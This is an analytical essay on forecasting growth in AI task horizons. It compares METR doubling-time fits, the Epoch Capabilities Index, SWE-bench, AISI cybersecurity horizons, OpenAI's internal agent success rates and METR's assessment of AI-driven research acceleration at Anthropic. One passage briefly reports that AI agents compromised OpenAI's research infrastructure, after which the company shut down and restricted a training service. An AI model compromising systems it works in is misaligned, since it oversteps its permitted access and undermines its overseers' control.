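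| What really happened | Fit to models since January 2024 | Fit to models since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 2.9 doublings in December 2024, then a doubling every 7 months | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Doubling every 3.5 months until the end of 2025, then every 7 months | 3.9 months | 4.5 months |
| Doubling every 3.5 months throughout | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

A fit that starts in 2024 gives a doubling time between 3.5 and four months under all three histories, and METR's measurements are not precise enough to tell them apart. A fit that starts in 2025 would distinguish them much better. A doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore strong evidence against a finished jump only if it is fitted to models released after the jump. It is weaker evidence against a slowdown that began in 2026, and almost no evidence against one that began in the second half of that year.

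Evidence from inside one company also goes against an early slowdown. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in this judgement, having changed its mind several times during the investigation.

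If the cost of reinforcement learning had mainly determined progress at Anthropic, growth should have weakened over this period. METR's finding does not refute the arithmetic of compute shares, since better algorithms or AI's growing role in its own development could have outweighed a real decline. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), from 80,000 Hours, reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted so long. Outsiders cannot properly check that reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. The measure behind the estimate also covers only tasks with easily checked answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

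The results from Anthropic's public models alone are still consistent with thezvi's description of a single jump at Claude Mythos. But a forecaster would still have to explain why no further jump should follow. Suppose that horizons double every 248 days and also jump by 2.9 doublings every 18 months. The average doubling time is then 3.5 months, the same as if the rate had changed permanently. Treating reasoning as a one-time event therefore gives a slow forecast only if companies find nothing comparable afterwards.

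So far, little evidence supports the forecasts of a slowdown in 2026. A jump that was complete by early 2025 is the least likely of the three hypotheses, because the models released since then have kept up roughly the fast rate. A temporary acceleration remains quite possible, since the cost argument holds for compute and the measurements cannot yet rule out a recent change. This uncertainty matters little for a one-month horizon, which would arrive in May 2027 if fast growth lasts and in September 2027 if it stops at the end of 2026. For a horizon of one work year, the two dates are 17 months apart.

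## Comparing the trend with other measures of progress

Series built from other tasks can help show whether the faster growth since 2024 comes from the AI models or from METR's way of measuring them. Each series leaves out some part of METR's method, such as its tasks, its human times or its success curves. However, none is fully independent of METR's data, because they all cover much the same models.

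### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses no human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how it combines scores from many benchmarks. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Old models score almost nothing on FrontierMath, while new ones would get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an early test of common sense. To place all models on one scale, the team assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

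score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one helps place them on the same scale, because its two scores indicate how much harder the new one is. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The published ECI uses the same method with larger numbers.

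Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two joined lines to the leading models and comparing their slopes. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was at least twice the first. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, an increase of 1.95 times that fell just under their threshold.

They also tested the procedure on artificial data. With moderate noise, it detected a true twofold acceleration within two or three months. But it also falsely detected accelerations in 38% of the artificial series that had none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the procedure never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise the odds of one by a factor of only about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38). The team recommends using the procedure as a prompt for further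 investigation.

The scores of individual models are more informative. Capability rose by 0.15 units a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and by 0.71 units a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. METR's horizons also grew slowly in the first period and quickly in the second. The index does not depend on how long tasks take people, so the easy stretch of METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes can't be the main cause of the faster growth. In the second period, the index grew fastest between GPT-4o and o1, at about 0.9 units a year, and slowed to 0.55 between o1 and GPT-5. Like the horizons, the index is compatible with a jump followed by moderately faster growth.

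Ho and colleagues converted the index into task horizons by fitting a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and testing it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The two slopes then correspond to doubling times of 6.4 months before April 2024 and 3.3 months after. These are close to METR's own figures, partly because the 3.69 comes from METR's horizons. Only the ratio between the two slopes is independent evidence.

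The paper also extends a single trend of 0.55 units a year to a capability of 4.4 in October 2028, when it gives the horizon as 17 weeks. By the formula, 4.4 units is about 1,900 hours, or roughly one work year. That equals 48 working weeks or 11 calendar weeks. The paper's figure is closer to the latter, so it appears to count all 168 hours in a week. Someone who read it as 17 working weeks would think the forecast much more cautious than it is.

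The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the rescaled index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's in-house version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

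The difference between them is too small to show a further acceleration, since the versions and periods also differ. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus cited a graph by Naam and wrote that Claude Mythos was not far off the ECI's trend, although its METR horizon had caused alarm. METR's finding of faster growth after October 2025 covers only Anthropic's models.

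### SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 207 days on their own tasks. Taken literally, a 70-day doubling time starting from Claude Opus 4.5 would bring the one-month crossing date forward to November 2026.

The main reason to doubt the 70-day doubling time is how the benchmark records task length. Annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. METR's contractors had no such preparation, so their times include learning the code. Leaving out that time shortens the estimates for easy tasks far more than those for hard ones.

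Suppose that learning the code takes an hour. A five-minute repair then takes a newcomer 65 minutes, and a four-hour repair takes five hours. If AI progresses from the first repair to the second, it gains 2.2 doublings measured by the newcomer's total time but 5.6 measured by repair time alone, so its progress looks two and a half times as fast. A much smaller distortion would be enough to shorten the doubling time that METR found for models since 2024 from 109 days to 70.

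A second reason for caution is that when Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores alone, their predictions for models left out of the fit were worse than guessing the average. The benchmark is evidence of rapid growth on software tasks, but forecasts should not use its doubling time.

### Cybersecurity tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put the doubling time at roughly eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* dates that estimate to November 2025 and gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for models since late 2024. If the earlier estimate included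 older models, part of the drop comes from fitting the trend to a different period.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. Reaching a horizon of one work month would take 9.3 more doublings. The trend would reach it in December 2031 if each doubling takes eight months, and in May 2029 if each takes 4.7 months.

The horizons of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. AISI says it cannot tell whether the two models are exceptions or part of a faster trend. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five, so there is little evidence for an upper limit on either model's horizon.

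AISI also stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Newer models gain the most from larger budgets, so the limit probably makes growth look slower than it is. The data on human times are also weak, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. The choice of models matters less, since the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

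AISI fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons since o1-preview and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The cyber series has a doubling time close to that, though it uses different tasks and different human experts.

Every trend line in this field gives a model one date and one score, which is a weakness because the model's abilities can change after that date. A later version of Mythos Preview, for example, did better than the one AISI had tested first. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and a second simulated attack that no model had managed before.

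### Horizons on real work

Naam's November 2026 objection concerns real research work inside the AI companies. He estimates 80% horizons of nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Horizons calculated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He considers the horizons implied by *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, more than 100 times too long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the scenario implied.

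The second claim matters more for forecasts, because a slower slope delays distant dates far more than near ones.

Part of the gap comes from the conversion of index scores, which puts the benchmark horizon at almost nine hours, or 33 times Naam's OpenAI figure of 16 minutes. METR measured a horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which is only 15 times Naam's figure. His figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

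The companies' own reports support Naam's claim about the level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and describes humans as still involved where AI has automated some components. As Naam notes, Google's chart of task success covers a single period. It therefore gives no growth rate, and his claim about the growth rate depends only on evidence from OpenAI.

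OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The next table gives rough horizons calculated from these four numbers. The calculation treats each band as a single task length, the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), and fits METR's logistic curve to the two points for each month.

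| Success standard | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 11.7 hours | 3.2 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data therefore show fast growth when the required success rate is low and very slow growth when it is high. The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the October curve is shallower, which keeps the 80% horizon short. Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% is compatible with a 50% horizon that doubles every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months.

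The 80% row is also the least reliable, because it depends on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. If success on the longer tasks had reached only 30% in October, the 80% doubling time would be 4.7 months instead of 19. A worse result would therefore produce faster growth, so this calculation is no basis for a forecast. Success rates on short tasks, measured in the same way over a longer period, would be much better evidence.

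### Why the two kinds of horizon may differ

OpenAI's data and METR's differ in what they count as success. For its first report, in September, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task succeeded, and left out the tasks whose outcome it could not determine. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI's November success rates are for agents working on their own.

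The tasks differ too. METR times contractors who are new to the code, while OpenAI's researchers delegate work in systems they know. Naam accepts that this could explain up to a tenfold gap. The remaining factor of 3.3 equals 1.7 doublings, or about six months of progress at METR's recent pace.

METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to work with, few limits on resources and little punishment for mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong if AI's horizons on real work are shorter but grow at a similar rate. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this possibility, since models did worse on the messier tasks in their set but improved on them at a similar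 rate. But even those tasks were scored automatically, so the result doesn't establish whether the same is true of research that needs judgement.

The mix of delegated tasks can change the slope even if the models stay the same. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks between August and October, but on only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. If a team moved from an even split between the two to one fifth communication and four fifths infrastructure, its overall success rate would fall from 56% to 48%. Changes in the mix can raise the slope if researchers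 learn which tasks suit the agents, or lower it if they trust better agents with harder work.

Naam's series also covers only four months. At METR's pace, the horizon should have grown about 2.2-fold between June and October, just over one doubling, and a different mix of tasks could hide a change of that size. Those months were unusual at OpenAI. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with heavy restrictions, and teams had to reorganise their work.

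### Shared training, and what a slower slope would do to the dates

The ECI and the cyber tasks make it unlikely that the faster growth is an artifact of METR's task set or its human completion times. They are much weaker evidence that AI progress has sped up on other kinds of work, because most benchmarks resemble the checkable problems used in reasoning training, so better training raises their scores together.

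Agreement between the series is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the errors of three series had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging them would be no more precise than averaging 1.15 independent series. As Lee points out, real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether a task was done well. The benchmarks include almost none of this, so another benchmark of checkable problems would add little evidence.

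Forecast dates depend heavily on whether horizons on real work are only shorter or also grow more slowly. The next table starts from the rough October horizons calculated above and shows when each would reach one work month.

| Doubling time on real work | 50% success, starting from 2.2 hours | 80% success, starting from 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | August 2028 | July 2029 |
| 5 months | May 2029 | August 2030 |
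| 7 months | June 2030 | March 2032 |
| 19 months | 2036 | 2041 |

If the time horizon on METR's tasks doubles every 3.6 months, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it reaches one month in March 2027. Starting from OpenAI's internal level with the same doubling time delays that date by 17 months. Lengthening the doubling time to seven months delays it by another 21 months.

If horizons on real tasks grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the gap between them widens, so a forecaster cannot correct for the difference by subtracting today's gap. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months and real ones every seven, the ratio between them would double about every seven and a half months. A 33-fold gap in late 2026 would be about 100-fold a year later.

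OpenAI's published success rates support the lower level well but give little support to the slowest rows of the table. Another year of data would help distinguish between the remaining rows, provided the company keeps the same method. Over that year, horizons on real work would grow tenfold if they doubled every 3.6 months, but only 3.3-fold if they doubled every seven months.

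## Letting the doubling time change during the forecast

A constant doubling time is an assumption. Each doubling could take slightly less or slightly more time than the one before, and over many doublings these small changes shift the forecast date by years.

Let T be the time the next doubling takes, and suppose that every later doubling takes r times as long as the last. The second doubling takes r × T, the third r² × T, and n doublings take

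T × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If r is 1, every doubling takes T and the total is n × T, as in the earlier forecasts. If r is below 1, growth is superexponential.

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is 8.55 doublings short of one work year. With T at 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, those doublings take 3.1 years if r is 1. They take 2.1 years if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 4.5 years if each is 10% longer. The next table gives the dates for one work year and for 125 work years (250,000 hours), a target that some forecasters use for fully automated coding.

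| r | One work month | One work year | 125 work years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | May 2027 | January 2028 | October 2028 | June 2029 |
| 0.95 | July 2027 | June 2028 | November 2029 | January 2033 |
| 1 | September 2027 | December 2028 | June 2031 | never |
| 1.05 | November 2027 | August 2029 | January 2034 | never |
| 1.1 | January 2028 | May 2030 | January 2038 | never |

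The choice of r matters less than the choice of fitting window for a one-month horizon, because changing r shifts the forecast date by only eight months. The forecast dates for a horizon of 125 work years span more than nine years, depending on r.

### Why the horizon can become infinite on a finite date

With r at 0.9, the first three doublings take 131, 118 and 106 days. The tenth takes 51 days and the thirtieth only six. There is no last doubling, but the time they take together has a limit. As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches

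T / (1 − r)

which is 1,310 days here. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon in June 2029.

That date is extremely sensitive to r. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the wait, and raising it to 0.99 moves the date to 2061. The formula also stops describing anything measurable well before the horizon becomes infinite, because companies release models only every few months and nobody can time a person on a task that takes 10,000 years. An infinite horizon is better read as the point at which a task's length no longer affects whether the model can do it.

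Even a large difference in r is hard to detect in a year of data. One year after Opus 4.5, the formula gives a horizon of 46 hours if r is 0.9, 37 hours if it is 1, and 32 hours if it is 1.1. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone runs from about three to twelve hours, so measurements are too noisy to distinguish the three values. Yet changing r from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the forecast date for a horizon of one work year by almost two and a half years.

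### Reasons for doublings to get shorter

In his METR note on the limits of time horizons, mentioned earlier, Thomas Kwa expects horizons to grow superexponentially eventually. He reasons that an artificial general intelligence that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

In a simple model of errors, an AI makes a fatal mistake at a steady rate of λ per hour of human working time. It completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt), so its 50% horizon is 0.69/λ hours. For Opus 4.5, λ would be about 0.13. If developers halve λ every 131 days, the horizon doubles every 131 days and r is 1.

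If developers instead lower λ by equal amounts, it falls from 0.13 to 0.065 in the first 131 days and to zero in the next 131. Each doubling of the horizon then takes half as long as the last, so r is 0.5, and the horizon would have become infinite in August 2026. Kinniment and colleagues were still estimating a doubling time from recent models that November, so this did not happen. The argument makes an r below 1 plausible at some point, but it doesn't show when the change would occur.

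A second reason for shorter doublings is that AI speeds up AI research. Suppose each doubling of the horizon needs d times as much research as the last, while the better models make research g times as fast. Then

r = d / g

If each doubling needs 10% more research but makes research 20% faster, r is 1.1/1.2, or 0.92. If each doubling instead needs 20% more research and makes research 10% faster, r is 1.09 and growth slows even though AI is helping. Growth keeps accelerating only if g stays above d. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR on a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research.

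Speeding up one part of research has a limited effect on the whole. If AI makes half of the work twelve times as fast, but the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Further gains in the first half can never make research more than twice as fast.

### Reasons for doublings to get longer

The main reason to expect r above 1 is that growth in compute would eventually slow. A training run that cost $1 billion and tripled in cost every year would cost $243 billion after five years. Few companies could afford many more years of that growth. After that, compute could grow only as fast as falling chip prices and rising revenue allowed.

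Suppose that compute has been growing fourfold a year, that horizons have been doubling every 131 days, and that all progress comes from compute. If compute growth then slows to twofold a year, compute and horizons both double half as often, so the doubling time of horizons lengthens to 262 days. If only half of the progress comes from compute, and the half from better methods continues at its earlier pace, the doubling time lengthens to 175 days.

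The effect on a forecast depends on when the slowdown starts. If it starts at the end of 2027, the one-month crossing date of September 2027 doesn't change. The one-year date moves from December 2028 to April 2029 if compute accounts for half of progress, and to December 2029 if it accounts for all of it. The April date is probably too early, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill has studied this link between slower compute growth and task horizons with other co-authors.

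The commentary *METR Time Horizons* included a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026, partly because reinforcement learning can't keep growing so cheaply. Earlier in 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one unusually strong model might reflect an increase in training compute that its developer could not sustain. He also thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. METR later examined both points at Anthropic.

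### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work required the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment.

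The main result METR could publish is a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

Part of the increase comes from unreleased models. METR had data on three of them, whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to the Indian Express. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times without the newest models, and thezvi says that including them raised the estimate to 1.9. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, though Luisa Rodriguez, who presented the findings for 80,000 Hours, says that almost every version came out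 near two.

METR estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain. If the 80% applies to the extra growth, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without that use of AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Part of the evidence that METR could publish for the 80% is timing. Rodriguez notes that the index began to rise faster around when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also said that AI finds useful directions for them. One told METR that people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which work. Claude still mostly assists human researchers, and there are only early signs of it doing major research on its own.

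Staff surveys suggest much larger effects, but they are poor evidence. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal polls and one person's productivity differs from the company's pace. If half of the work is unaffected, as in the earlier example, a company could see a 12-fold gain on the rest and still move less than twice as fast.

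Kwa (2026) estimated researchers' productivity from code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Doubling researchers' output would also less than double progress if compute limits how many experiments they can run.

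Anthropic's redactions removed most of the case for the 80% figure from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The Indian Express quotes him as saying Anthropic redacted the causes of the speed-up because they are commercially sensitive and publishing them could help other companies go faster.

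### Whether the earlier pace was unusually slow

METR's estimated speed-up is the ratio of recent growth to earlier growth, so it is too high if the earlier growth was unusually slow. Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% faster than its actual pace in those years, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

A comparison with other developers gives some support to this caveat. Bot Mutiny reports that the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its real position, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

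The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still active in November 2026, proposes a more specific cause. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and the field as a whole did not speed up twice. On this account, Anthropic's scores accelerated because it adopted large-scale reasoning training, a year later than OpenAI did.

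This is a serious alternative, because it also explains why the faster growth has lasted, which a hiring spree or a single breakthrough would not. OpenAI's growth also stayed fast after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. A lasting acceleration therefore does not by itself show that AI caused it. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes probably played a large role at the start, in late 2025.

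Ord argues that much larger training runs, like the one that produced Claude Mythos, usually bring a single jump in ability. Removing that jump gives him a lower figure, with Anthropic's growth only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that benchmark scores were just the part Anthropic left in. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

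METR's estimate could also be too low. Further automation of research may already be increasing the pace, and a benchmark index can miss progress on problems harder than any it contains. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores aren't rising much faster than before, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### What the assessment implies for r

If the acceleration was a single change of pace, r is 1 before and after it, and a forecaster only needs a new doubling time. Starting from a doubling time of 131 days, a speed-up of 1.9 times gives 69 days, and one of 1.4 times gives 94 days. Kinniment and colleagues estimated 110 days for recent models, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. METR's horizons cover many developers and only public models, so they could easily show less of a speed-up than Anthropic's internal index.

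If AI's contribution has instead been growing steadily, r is below 1. At 110 days each, 3.3 doublings fit into a year. If AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast over that year, each doubling took about 15% less time than the last, so r is 0.85. With that r and a doubling time of 110 days in November 2026, the horizon becomes infinite in late 2028. The low end of METR's range is a total speed-up of 1.3. If we again count only AI's 80% share, r is 0.94 and the horizon becomes infinite in late 2031.

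Neither date should serve as a forecast, because both apply one company's trend to the whole field and assume that AI's help keeps growing in proportion to the number of doublings. METR fitted a single change of slope in October 2025, and its public data are too sparse to show whether the pace has kept rising since.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI system will be able to take over a leading AI company's coding. It calls such a system an Automated Coder. The group has updated its dates since publishing that scenario. Its model extends the trend in task horizons but lets the doubling time change.

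The "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" parameter, which corresponds to d in the formula above, sets how much harder each doubling is than the one before. A value of 1 makes every doubling equally hard, and a lower value makes later doublings easier. The calendar time for each doubling also depends on how fast research is moving, so horizons can grow superexponentially even with the factor at 1 if research speeds up.

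In his note for METR, Kwa objects that the model's dates depend heavily on this factor, for which there is little data. He says changing it can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder to anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

In the simpler formula, the forecast date depends heavily on r. Starting from Opus 4.5, with T at 131 days and a target of 125 work years, an r of 0.88 gives June 2028 and an r of 1.18 gives late 2049. The next doubling after Opus 4.5 takes 131 days in both cases. The gap comes from the later doublings, because the effect of a small change in r compounds over fifteen of them.

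Past horizons give only a rough estimate of r. About ten doublings separate the middle of the first period in the next table from the middle of the last, so a steady change from one pace to the other would need an r of 0.92. That looks like evidence for superexponential growth, but the pace did not change steadily:

| Period | Average doubling time |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 (2019–2022) | 290 days |
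| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (2022–2023) | 130 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (2023–2024) | 830 days |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2024–2025) | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (2025) | 120 days |

A single r cannot describe this sequence. The 0.92 could equally come from one break or jump in 2024, with steady doubling before and after. Applying 0.92 to another fifteen doublings assumes that events like the arrival of reasoning models will keep happening at a similar rate.

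Setting r to exactly 1 is also a guess about future doublings rather than a neutral choice, and the arguments about feedback and unlimited task lengths give some reason to set it lower. Kwa's criticism applies to the precision of any date that depends on r, including one from a model that omits r, because omitting it is equivalent to fixing it at 1.

### Moss's comparison of four curves

Jonas Moss, whose 80% horizons the section on measurement discussed, tested whether METR's data favour any particular shape of growth. His statistical model estimates the difficulty of each task, the ability of each AI model and the growth of ability over time all at once. He fitted it four times to METR's enlarged task set, with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) as the latest model, and changed only the curve for growth:

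- a straight line, which means a constant doubling time
- a quadratic, in which the number of doublings per year changes by the same amount every year
- a power law, which can bend either way and in his fit bent upwards
- a saturating curve, which levels off

All four curves fitted about equally well. Moss scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points, which he considered too little to choose between them. Their Brier scores, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, were almost identical at 0.067.

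The curves gave very different forecasts. With the saturating curve, the horizon almost never reached one month, because it levelled off too soon. Moss gave the example of a forecaster who accepts superexponential growth and weights the quadratic and the power law equally. That forecaster's average date for a horizon of 125 years at 80% success is April 2031, or June 2030 if they count only tasks of average difficulty for their length.

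A constant doubling time gives a later date than April 2031. Moss estimates the best model's 80% horizon at roughly six minutes when he includes the full range of task difficulty. Reaching 125 work years from there requires 21 doublings, which would take until early 2033 at four months each.

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would rule out some of the curves, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best. Moss then added the older models and found that the four curves again fit about equally well, with scores at most about three points apart. But with the older models included, the series has a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well. He thought a line with a break around o1 would probably look better, but did not fit one.

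The nine leading models from the section on fitting windows allow a rough version of that comparison. The next table shows three curves extended from Opus 4.5's measured horizon, with the total squared error of each. A single straight line has an error of 10.9.

| Curve | Error | One work month | One work year | 125 work years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two joined lines, faster since May 2024 | 1.6 | March 2027 | January 2028 | November 2029 |
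| One slope with a jump after GPT-4o | 2.1 | April 2029 | September 2031 | June 2036 |
| Quadratic | 3.6 | April 2027 | February 2028 | August 2029 |

The quadratic fits worse than the other two curves, but it has one fewer parameter. Its doubling time starts at 108 days, compared with 93 for the joined lines, and then shrinks, so the two curves give similar dates. If the doubling time stayed at 108 days, the one-year date would be four months later, in June 2028, and the 125-year date almost a year later, in mid-2030.

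For horizons of up to a work year, the dates from these fits therefore depend much more on whether the rise of 2024 was a jump or a change of pace than on whether doublings keep getting shorter. The quadratic bends gradually, so the bend takes longer to have a large effect. A forecaster with a target of 125 work years must extend the curve by another 15 doublings, more than METR has measured since GPT-2.

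## Stating a forecast so that the dependence shows

Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's three doubling times gives dates from December 2027 to July 2030 for a horizon of one work year. A forecaster who doesn't want to choose a fitting window can average the doubling times, but different ways of averaging give different dates.

### Combining the windows

Opus 4.5's horizon is 8.55 doublings short of one work year. With equal weights, the three doubling times (196.5, 130.8 and 88.6 days) average 138.6 days, which gives a crossing date in February 2029. Averaging the three dates gives the same answer. A forecaster could just as well average the growth rates instead, which are 1.86, 2.79 and 4.12 doublings a year. These average 2.92, or one doubling every 125 days, which moves the date to October 2028.

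The answers differ because the wait is proportional to the doubling time but inversely proportional to the growth rate. Raising growth from 1.86 to 2.79 doublings a year shortens the wait by 18 months, while the larger rise from 2.79 to 4.12 shortens it by only 12. Averaging the rates therefore gives too little weight to the long wait in the slow case.

| Quantity averaged, with equal weights | Crossing date for one work year |
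|---|---|
| Doubling times, or the dates themselves | February 2029 |
| Logarithms of the doubling times | December 2028 |
| Growth rates | October 2028 |
| Predicted horizons on each day | April 2028 |

Averaging the predicted horizons gives the earliest date because the fastest trend dominates the average. For late April 2028, the three trends predict horizons of about 5,300, 570 and 120 hours. These average 2,000 hours, although two of the three are far below that.

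If one of the three paces will hold throughout, and each is equally likely, the expected date is February 2029. Averaging the growth rates is appropriate if horizons instead grow at each pace for an equal amount of time. Neither assumption fits METR's windows well. The windows overlap, so weighting them equally counts the models since 2024 three times, and the 130.8-day estimate already combines the slow growth of 2023 with the faster growth that followed.

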